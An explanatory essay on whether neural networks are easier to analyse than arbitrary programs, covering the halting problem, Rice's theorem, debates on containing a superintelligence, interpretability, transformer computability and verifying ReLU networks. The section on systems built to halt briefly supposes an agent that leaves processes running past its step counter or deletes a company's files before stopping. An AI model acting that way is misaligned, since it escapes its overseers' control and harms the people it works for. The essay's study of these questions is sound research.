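# Are neural networks easier to analyse than arbitrary programs?

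## Programs, neural networks and the questions asked of them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training has adjusted. Neural networks classify images, translate text and write code, and for several of these tasks no programmer had found a way to write the instructions directly. The people who build and use these networks therefore have working programs that nobody designed in detail, and they want to know what those programs will do and how.

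No method can reliably determine even whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A neural network is also a program, but a restricted one. The most common kinds perform a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations and then stop. How much this restriction helps with analysis depends on the question and on what we accept as an answer.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program stops on a given input. A program that only prints one line stops, while one that consists of an endless loop does not. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if a single algorithm gives the right answer on every instance in finite time. Work that Alan Turing published in 1937 implies that the halting problem is not decidable.

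The proof is short. Suppose someone had written an algorithm halts(P, x) that always finishes, returning "yes" if program P stops on input x and "no" if it does not. Programs are text, so one program can take the text of another as its input, or even its own text. Now write a program g that takes a text P and does the following:

> If halts(P, P) returns "yes", loop for ever. If it returns "no", stop.

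Suppose we run g on its own text. If halts(g, g) returns "yes", g loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns "no", g stops, which also makes the answer wrong. Any version of halts therefore makes a mistake on at least one case. Running the program under study doesn't solve this problem. A run can confirm that a program stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

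Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program squares its input. To find out whether some program *a* stops on input *i*, one could write a program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, and then returns *n*². This program squares its input if *a* stops on *i*, and otherwise never returns anything. Running the checker on *t* would therefore settle whether *a* stops on *i*, which no algorithm can do in general. With small adjustments, the same argument works for any other non-trivial property.

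Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output goes with which input. It does not cover questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement, which a simple search can answer. Nor does it cover questions about a bounded run. Whether a program stops within five steps is decidable, because one can run it for five steps. This is a property of the program and not of the function, since two programs may compute the same function, one in four steps and the other in four thousand. The theorem also does not rule out tools that sometimes return "unknown". Programmers have built such tools for the halting problem and used them to prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish.

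These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. For any one program and input, either "always print yes" or "always print no" is an algorithm that gives the right answer, and neither Turing's nor Rice's argument rules out a proof of which one it is. Such a proof isn't guaranteed to exist, though, because Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that any fixed, consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about particular programs unproved.

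### The theorems in arguments about AI safety

Safety is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is one of several papers that draw large conclusions from this. It considers a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the best human minds, and examines whether a function Harm(R, D) could decide if a program R, given the state of the world D, will harm humans. The proof constructs a program that first runs an arbitrary computation and then executes a routine that harms people. This program does harm if and only if the arbitrary computation stops, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. The paper concludes that strict containment is impossible, and that even in the best case the error rate may be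 very small but is never zero.

The following month, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge accepted the proof but rejected the conclusion in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Engineers reason about much larger specific programs every day, and people working in formal verification have proved that an operating system meets a specification. The researchers compare this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

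The comparison is right about Rice's theorem but doesn't fully answer the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, who assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. If one fixed program can simulate all the others, then whether it will do harm on a given input is undecidable even though there is only one program to examine, because the input can contain any program. CSER's better answer is that engineers could build a very capable system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

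Alfonseca and colleagues, however, argue that restricted classes of programs do not help here, because superintelligent machines will use Turing-complete languages (languages that can express any computation) and will take the state of the world as input. The point about languages is weak, because a program that just prints "I am not dangerous" is predictable even if it is written in a Turing-complete language. The point about inputs is stronger, but a large and messy input makes a program hard to check, which is not the same as undecidable.

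Recent papers still use the argument. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) applies it to an AI system that checks programs for predefined "harmful" behaviour. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But proving something about one program doesn't require a checker that can handle every program, and the 2026 argument applies to a given network only if someone shows that the network is expressive enough.

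In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that safety is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems but note that the usual networks are not arbitrary. Each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. An input of L bits has only 2^L possible values, so in principle one could run the network on all of them and check every output. Instead, Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, or placing a filter after the network that replaces any output a judging function rejects. The filter requires no understanding of the network, but they concede that writing the judging function is the main practical difficulty.

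In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a check of one finite system does not extend to all finite systems. The objection rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. It matters for a system that rewrites itself, because a certificate for one version does not guarantee anything about the next, but much less for a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. Gumbau Mezquita allows that one can certify a single fixed structure at a single moment, and describes the obstacle there as the amount of computation required, which is prohibitive in the worst case, rather than undecidability.

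So for an ordinary fixed network, the two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. But the appeal to everyday engineering overlooks the fact that engineers usually verify programs that they or their colleagues wrote, often with the proof in mind. CSER recommends writing transparent code for this reason. Training, by contrast, produces a network without comments, a design document, or any separate statement of what its parts are for.

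### What a neural network computes

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers once, without loops. (Recurrent networks do loop, and some can simulate any program.) Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a value, its activation, that depends on the input. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a number, the weight of the connection between the two units. It adds up the products and a constant, the bias, then applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function between them, any number of layers could be replaced by a single linear formula.

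Take a unit with two inputs, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 1. For the inputs 2 and 1,

z = 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1 + 1 = 1, and max(0, 1) = 1.

For the inputs 2 and 3,

z = 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 + 1 = −1, and max(0, −1) = 0.

A forward pass through a network repeats this calculation many times. A schoolchild could check any single step, but the whole is hard to understand because there are so many steps and we don't know what the quantities stand for.

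Training sets the weights and biases by gradient descent, usually starting from random values. For each example, it compares the network's output with the desired output and expresses the error as a number. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error.

If the unit above should have produced 3 for the inputs 2 and 1 but produced 1, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error is −8 for the weight 0.5, −4 for the weight −1, and −4 for the bias. Multiplying each slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracting the result from the corresponding weight or bias changes the weights to 0.9 and −0.8 and the bias to 1.2. For the same inputs the unit now gives 2.2, and the error has fallen to 0.64.

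The update also changes the unit's output for the inputs 2 and 3 from 0 to 0.6, although that pair played no part in the update. Real training runs make huge numbers of updates like this to huge numbers of weights, so the final value of any one weight reflects a great many examples.

### Weights compared with a compiled program

Compiling source code produces a binary, a file of machine instructions without the programmer's comments and usually without the variable names. Reverse engineers work out what a binary does when they don't have the source code. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, proposes that a trained network is the same sort of object as a binary, and that the people who study it have nearly the same job as reverse engineers. The first two columns below follow his comparison. The last column applies it to the unit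 from the example, before training changed it.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover how a network computes its output | Finding out what the unit is for |
| Program binary | Parameters: the weights and biases | 0.5, −1 and 1 |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture: the layout of the layers and the operations in them | Multiply, add, apply max(0, z) |
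| Program state, or memory | Activations | The value 1, for inputs 2 and 1 |
| Variable, or memory location | A unit, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mix of several units' values) | The unit, if its value stands for something |

The analogy depends heavily on the bottom row. A reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, and a weight likewise has meaning only through the activations it connects. Until someone identifies what the second input and the unit measure, the −1 in the example shows only that the input counts against the unit. Olah therefore regards finding the variables as arguably the central task. A network has no list of its variables, and treating each unit as one variable often fails because some units respond to several unrelated things.

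The analogy also suggests a reason to study a network's weights instead of just testing it on examples. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so no amount of sampling can cover it. Reverse engineers of ordinary software cope with the same problem because code is a finite description of what a program does on all inputs, and weights describe a network in the same way. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people have often eventually understood them.

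This argument is that understanding a network is possible, not that it is easy. Olah himself expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and it could well be harder. Most binaries were compiled from source code, in which a person had divided the problem into pieces that made sense to people. Training produces a network without that step, so it is only a hypothesis that the network contains such pieces.

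Neural networks seem easier to analyse than brains. In an earlier essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists what researchers can do with a network that neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, or can do only with great difficulty, though he adds that he knows little about actual neuroscience. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same units the next day. They can also read all of a network's weights, whereas neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and such a map would not include the strengths of the connections.

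Vision networks also reuse the same weights at every position in the image, which in early layers can cut the number of distinct units by a factor of 10,000 or more. The essay counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, which is few enough to study one by one. It puts the number of neurons in the first visual area of the human brain at some 150 million.

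Researchers can intervene just as easily, by switching a unit off, fixing its value or editing single weights. In one experiment that *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* cites, switching off certain units in an image generator removed trees and windows from its pictures. In another, doing so stopped a game-playing agent from detecting one particular enemy and left its other skills intact. Because a network is a file, everyone can work on the same one. Olah's colleagues all know a certain unit of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it and can never share it with other researchers.

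Almost all of this is equally true of ordinary software. A programmer with a debugger can record the whole of memory, read every instruction, patch the program as it runs and send a colleague an exact copy. Repeated weights are also similar to a function written once and called in many places. These properties make a network easier to study than a brain, but they don't settle whether it is easier to study than a program.

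Feature visualisation differs from the other items on the list because it relies on a gradient, which ordinary programs rarely have. An investigator starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step so that a chosen unit responds more and more strongly. The network's output changes smoothly enough with its input that the investigator can use the gradient to choose each adjustment. In an ordinary program, changing one character of the input may leave the output exactly as it was or turn it into something unrelated.

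### Four questions about a network

"Can anyone analyse this network?" runs together at least four questions.

- Does it stop?
- What does it do on a whole set of inputs? For example, does it give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph of a road sign?
- What does a part of it encode, such as a unit or a weight?
- Why did training produce that part, and not some other?

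The halting problem limits what we can know about whether arbitrary programs stop, and Rice's theorem limits what we can know about their behaviour across all inputs. Neither directly addresses what a part of a program or network encodes. Rice's theorem is about the function computed, and networks with quite different internals can compute the same function, so the function alone does not settle what a unit encodes. For example, if we double the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halve the weights that lead out of it, the unit's activation doubles but every output of the network stays the same.

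It is even harder to tell why training produced a particular part, because the finished network does not contain that information. Many combinations of training examples, example order and starting values could have given the small unit above its weights of 0.9 and −0.8 and its bias of 1.2. Finding out which combination did requires the training data and a record of the run.

It also matters whether a question is feasible to answer, because a decidable question can still take more time and computing power than anyone has. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, such as a small scan of one handwritten digit, has 784 bits, so the exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe would take 2^784 runs, or roughly 10^236. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms. With a 20-bit input, the same check takes about a million runs, which a laptop can manage.

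Suppose the laptop finishes and the property holds in every case. The question was decidable and the check was feasible, but nobody has learned why the network behaves as it does. Understanding is separate from decidability and feasibility, and a person can have it without either. For example, a program of a few lines can go through combinations of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Any programmer can see how it works, but nobody knew whether it would ever stop until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s.

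## Does a neural network always stop?

### A single forward pass

A feedforward network always stops, and anyone who knows its architecture can calculate in advance how many operations it will perform. A layer with m inputs and n units performs mn multiplications, mn additions and n applications of the non-linear function. A small digit classifier with 784 inputs, a layer of 100 units and 10 outputs therefore performs 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 multiplications for every image, whatever the image shows.

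Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, accept inputs of different lengths. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a fixed number of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which score pairs of positions and use the scores to pass information between them. A head calculates at most n² scores for a text of n tokens. The amount of work depends on the length of the text but not on its content, so one pass through the layers must end.

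An ordinary program also always stops, however long or obscure it is, if it has no loops or only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, such as "do this for each of the 784 pixels". The halting problem arises from loops that continue until some condition holds. A forward pass always stops because it has no loops of that kind, not because it is part of a neural network.

The restriction also limits what the network can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits of fixed depth can do everything a standard transformer does in a single pass. Following a path through a large graph seems to need many consecutive steps, and a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) write in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, unless some widely held conjectures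 are false, no transformer that answers immediately can decide for graphs of every size whether a path connects two given points.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes a new state at each step from the old state and the next input. If it stops when the input ends, it takes ten steps to process ten inputs. But it can also run until a particular unit switches on, in which case it may never stop.

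In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, which has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape. The difficulty is to fit an unlimited tape into a fixed number of units, and the solution is to store it in the digits of a number. Take a stack of binary symbols, of which only the top one is accessible. If we write each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3 in base 4, the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

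q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

The number q is at least 3/4 when the top symbol is 1, and between 1/4 and 1/2 when it is 0. A unit that computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 outputs the top symbol. Computing 4q − 3 removes a 1 from the top, which turns the stack 1, 0, 1 into 7/16, the number for the stack 0, 1. Computing q/4 + 3/4 puts another 1 on top. Networks already compute weighted sums like these. Two stacks can represent the machine's tape, with one stack for the symbols on each side of the reading head.

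Each symbol takes two bits, so a 64-bit number can hold 32 symbols. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) accordingly describes the result as applying to networks with unbounded precision and unbounded computation time. On real hardware, a network with k units of b bits each has at most 2^(kb) hidden states, and the simulation fails when the tape no longer fits in the available bits.

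Some questions about recurrent networks with unlimited precision are undecidable even when the networks always stop. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), cover networks that read a string one letter per step and then accept or reject it, so every run ends. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one string.

The proof starts with probabilistic automata, which have a finite number of states and move between them at random as they read letters. Bollig's example has two states, q1 and q2, and starts in q1. On the letter a, it moves to q1 with probability 1/3 and to q2 with probability 2/3, from either state. On the letter b, it switches to the other state. The automaton accepts a string if the probability of being in q1 after reading it is at least 1/2. That probability is 1/3 for "a", which it rejects, and 2/3 for "ab", which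 it accepts.

To turn the automaton into a network, Bollig uses hidden units to store the probability of each state. The letters a and b need different transition probabilities, however, while a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. He therefore splits each state in two, depending on the last letter read. Each of the four units now has incoming transitions for only one letter, so all the probabilities fit into a single set of weights. Every unit has a bias of −1, and the input adds 1 to the units that belong to the current letter. The other units end up at zero or below, because a probability cannot exceed 1, and ReLU sets them to zero. For the string "ab", the four units take these values:

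| Step | q1, last letter a | q2, last letter a | q1, last letter b | q2, last letter b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read a, before ReLU | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Read a, after ReLU | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Read b, before ReLU | −2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Read b, after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The output layer adds the two q1 units and compares the total with the threshold. Here 0 + 2/3 is more than 1/2, so the network accepts, as the automaton does.

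This construction works for every probabilistic automaton, so a method for deciding whether a network accepts anything would also work for automata, and would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. An instance of that problem assigns a first and a second binary string to each letter, and asks whether some sequence of letters gives the same result with the first strings as with the second. If the strings are 1 and 11 for a, and 110 and 10 for b, then "ab" is a solution, since both results are 1110. In harder instances the strings can encode the successive steps of a Turing machine, and nobody can say in advance how long the shortest solution will be.

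An automaton with two states can store such a spelling as a probability. If p is the probability that it is in its accepting state, reading 0 changes p to p/2 and reading 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2. The string 1110 takes p from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and then 7/16. Different spellings give different probabilities if they all begin with 1, and a simple recoding ensures that they do.

Bollig builds one automaton for each way of spelling, with accepting probabilities p₁ and p₂, and combines them into a third that accepts with probability p = (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2. This equals 1/2 exactly when the spellings match. To test for a minimum probability instead of an exact one, he uses the fact that p(1 − p) reaches its highest value, 1/4, only at p = 1/2. An automaton that accepts with probability p(1 − p) therefore accepts some string with probability at least 1/4 if and only if the correspondence problem has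 a solution.

Like the simulation of a Turing machine, this proof needs numbers with arbitrarily many digits, because each symbol in the spelling adds a digit. The notes include an exercise to show that the question becomes decidable if the hidden units can only output 0 or 1. With k units there are then at most 2^k hidden states, and a search can visit every state the network can reach.

### Language models with unlimited text

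Language models generate text autoregressively. The network reads the text so far and outputs one token, then the surrounding program appends that token to the input and runs the network again. Each pass stops, but the architecture doesn't limit the number of passes. Generation normally ends when the network outputs a special end token.

A model can also use its chain of thought, the tokens it generates before its answer, as memory. With enough of these tokens, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved in one step. The tape itself is not stored, so the transformer has to work out from these records which symbol is under the head.

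Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the record so far is "write 1, move right", "write 0, move right", "write 1, move left". Adding up the moves puts the head at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote 0, so the machine now reads 0. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how attention can both add up the moves and find the last visit to a cell.

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published the basic construction in 2021. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it to the decoder-only design of current language models, and their version generates one token for each step of the machine. Both versions use hard attention, which ignores all but the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight.

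*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax. The proof simulates counter machines, which have a few whole-number counters instead of a tape and can need exponentially more steps than a Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) also rounds the numbers, as real hardware does, and calculates that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens, but its network has to be larger for longer computations. The precision figures in this table follow that paper's comparison.

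| Construction | Attention | Precision | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | Separate encoder and decoder |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard, averaged over ties | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | A position cannot attend to itself; modified normalisation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, with scores scaled by the logarithm of the length | Grows in proportion to the number of Turing-machine steps | Some units with a sudden threshold; relative positions for general inputs |
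| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Grows extremely slowly | Depth and width grow with the logarithm of a time limit set in advance |

All four constructions also need a context that can grow with the computation, but a real model's context window has a fixed size. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote out the entire search failed once the text became too long. Making the models larger helped, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although the earlier theorems suggest that precision is the bottleneck.

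*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt and no limit on how many tokens it can generate. So no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether this transformer will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed this kind of universal program, but a real model with a fixed context window is not one.

How much a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it may generate. If that number grows logarithmically with the input length, the extra tokens add little computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with a polynomial number of tokens, their transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. In both cases the input length limits the number of tokens, so generation always ends. A transformer that can simulate every Turing machine cannot have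 this guarantee, because some Turing machines run forever. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues explicitly allow chains of thought that never finish.

The repetition can also happen inside the network. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers that generate one token, using L repetitions of the block, in place of L tokens. Halting doesn't depend on whether the steps appear as text or stay in the hidden state. The computation for each token stops if L is fixed, but it may not stop if the block repeats until some condition holds.

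### Fixed windows and random choices

The simplest way to choose tokens is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each choice depends only on a window of the last 1,000 tokens. There are then 50,000^1,000 possible windows, or about 10^4,699. Within that many steps, generation must either stop or repeat a window. The same window always leads to the same next token, so after a repeat the text cycles forever. Halting is therefore decidable, because we can run the model until it produces either the end token or a repeated window.

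In the worst case, this method takes too long to be useful. A computer that had generated a billion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^27. But some loops are short. If a model keeps repeating a four-token phrase, 1,004 tokens of repetition are enough to fill the window and then reproduce it exactly, which proves that the model will never stop. Some implementations keep intermediate results from tokens that have left the window. These results would have to repeat too, but they also occupy a finite amount of memory. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary deterministic program on a computer with M bits of memory, which has at most 2^M states.

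Many systems instead sample each token at random from the probabilities the network assigns. If the end token has a probability of at least p at every step, the chance that generation runs past n steps is at most (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. Generation then ends with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that it has ended.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that a language model stops with probability 1 if its probabilities of stopping at each step, given that the text has not ended yet, add up to infinity. This holds if the end token's probability is always at least some constant p > 0. A positive probability at each step is not enough, because if the probabilities were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all texts would never end.

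Many models do have such a minimum because normalisation keeps the hidden state within fixed limits, which also limits the scores that the network converts into probabilities (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020, *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*). *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular families of language models give infinite texts a total probability of zero. The minimum can be tiny, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and scores between −20 and 20, it could be as low as 10^−22, and a model that stayed at that minimum would write about 10^22 tokens on average.

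Systems often leave out improbable tokens when they sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Either method can exclude the end token. Welleck and colleagues construct a recurrent network that always ranks the end token last but gives it at least a fixed minimum probability. Generation from this network ends with probability 1 when the sampler uses all the tokens, but never ends if the sampler leaves out just the lowest-ranked token at each step.

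They also tested trained models. With greedy decoding, a simple recurrent network was still generating text after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence, for 12.35% of prompts. The figure was 1.53% for an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network. Nucleus sampling with a low threshold reduced the figures to 0.06% for the simple network and 0.13% for the LSTM, and sampling from all tokens reduced both to zero. GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, reached a limit of 500 tokens for 37.91% of prompts with greedy decoding. Some of these texts might have ended after the limit, especially when it was only 500 tokens, so the figures suggest endless generation but don't prove it.

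The easiest fix is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, but greedy decoding would still never choose it. Welleck and colleagues therefore also designed a model in which the probability of the end token rises with every step, at a minimum rate set by a number ε. At ε = 0.001, the end token has more than half of the total probability within about 700 steps, so even greedy decoding selects it. In GPT-2, this change eliminated the overlong texts but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 20.92 to 27.25.

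A token limit stops any language model, whatever the sampling rule, because the surrounding program counts the tokens and ends generation at the maximum. Any other program could be stopped in a similar way, with a limit on its steps. A token limit doesn't show whether the model would have stopped by itself, and it may cut off a good answer halfway through.

### Systems built to halt

A limit on each reply does not limit how long an agent runs, because an agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and feeds the results of its actions back into the model. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of their paper on machines that halt, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that every call can finish while the loop around it runs forever. They propose that the whole system should always reach a final state that no input can make it leave.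 This could be done with a global step counter, or with a parameter inside the model that forces its output to a final value after a certain number of steps. They also suggest an objective that penalises the system for running too long by more than any reward it could earn.

The penalty is much weaker than the counter. A counter outside the model works no matter what the model computes, whereas a penalty works only if training produces a model that pursues the objective. Ensuring that it does is the inner alignment problem, the main subject of the same paper. However, the counter stops only the processes it counts, so an agent that can start other programs or schedule tasks may leave something running after it has halted.

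Guaranteeing that a system halts doesn't limit what it does before then. An agent that deletes a company's files and then stops meets this requirement. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that halting makes alignment and other properties of the system decidable, but that isn't true in general. Bollig's recurrent networks halt on every string, yet no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one of them accepts any string.

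The claim does hold if the number of possible inputs is finite, because every input can then be checked in principle. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable amount, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10,000 times that many six-token prompts.

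## Proving what a network does on every input in a set

Running a network on every input is possible only if the set of inputs is finite. If an input can be any real number, such as a temperature, no series of runs can cover every case. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can still settle many questions about such infinite sets by reasoning about the weights instead of running the network on each input.

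### Turning a network into a formula

Verification means proving that a network satisfies a stated property on every input in a set. The first step is to describe the network in a formula. A ReLU unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights 0.5 and −1, bias 1 and activation y becomes

> z = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 1, and either (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Each case contains only weighted sums and comparisons. We describe a whole network by writing one such formula for every unit and joining them with "and", using the y of one unit as an x of the next. The combined formula is about as long as the list of weights.

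These formulas belong to linear real arithmetic, whose statements combine weighted sums of real numbers, comparisons, and the words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A formula may multiply a variable by a fixed number, such as a weight, but not by another variable. Linear real arithmetic is decidable, so every property of a ReLU network that we can express in it is decidable too.

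Bollig proves this with automata that read several numbers in parallel, one binary digit at a time. To check that x + y = z, an automaton only has to track the carry, so a few states are enough even for numbers with infinitely many digits. He builds automata for the other basic comparisons and shows how to combine them when a formula uses "and", "or", "not" or "there exists". A search through the finitely many states of the final automaton then determines whether the statement is true.

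Statements about whole numbers that use both addition and multiplication are undecidable, because they can describe the steps of any program. Alfred Tarski proved that the same kind of statement about real numbers is decidable. Formulas about real numbers cannot single out the whole numbers, which they would have to do to count a program's steps.

Robustness, the property that no change of input below a stated size changes the network's answer, fits into linear real arithmetic. Suppose a classifier gives image a the label c, and ε is the largest change we allow in any pixel. The classifier is robust at a unless there is an image x, with outputs y, for which

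> aᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ aᵢ + ε for every pixel i, and yⱼ ≥ y_c for some other label j.

A decision procedure either finds such an image or proves that none exists. Bollig instead limits the sum of the changes over all pixels, so one pixel can change a lot if the others barely change. This sum uses absolute values, each of which also splits into two linear cases.

The formula has to require robustness only around particular images. No classifier that uses two labels in a continuous region can be robust at every point there, because images on either side of the boundary between the labels can be arbitrarily close together.

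Bollig lists other properties that can be written in the same language. A bank could ask whether its network ever gives different answers to two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity. A company that wants to replace a large network with a small one could ask whether both give the same label to every input in a given set.

### A network that almost computes a maximum

Two of Bollig's examples have the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes

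> ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms together always equal x₂, so the output is x₂ plus the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂, which is max(x₁, x₂).

The second network has less readable weights:

> h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
> h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
> h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
> output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

It gives 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), each within 2% of the maximum.

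To find out how far it can be wrong when both inputs lie between 0 and 10, we can divide this square according to which units are on. The first unit is on everywhere except at the corner (0, 0). The second switches off when x₂ is less than 0.1/1.13, or about 0.0885, times x₁. The third is on when x₁ is greater than x₂. Within each of the resulting three regions the output is a single linear formula, and so is the error:

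| Region of the square | Units that are on | Output | Output minus true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ at least x₁ | h₁, h₂ | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 | −0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ + 0.07 |
| x₂ between 0.0885x₁ and x₁ | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | −0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 |
| x₂ below 0.0885x₁ | h₁, h₃ | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 |

A linear function on a region with straight sides takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The three regions have five corners between them. The error is 0.07 at (0, 0), 0.042 at (0, 10), −0.006 at (10, 10), 0.011 at (10, 0.885) and 0.853 at (10, 0), where the network outputs 10.853 instead of 10. So the error never exceeds 0.853 in the square.

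None of the three tests came from the bottom region, which covers 4.4% of the square. The error is above 0.5 on less than 1% of the square, and a hundred random tests would all miss that part about 43% of the time.

The formulas also show where the error comes from. The first unit adds 0.0792x₁ to the output, and the second normally offsets this by subtracting 0.084x₁. In the bottom region the second unit is off, so nothing offsets the 0.0792x₁.

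The bound holds only inside the square. At (−10, −10) all three units are off and the network outputs 0.07, although the maximum of the two inputs is −10.

### The cost of a proof

Three units can be on or off in eight combinations, of which only three mattered here. Each additional unit can double the number. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. This is far too many to check, but far fewer than the 10^236 possible black-and-white images of that size. Checking every combination would also cover images with any shade of grey.

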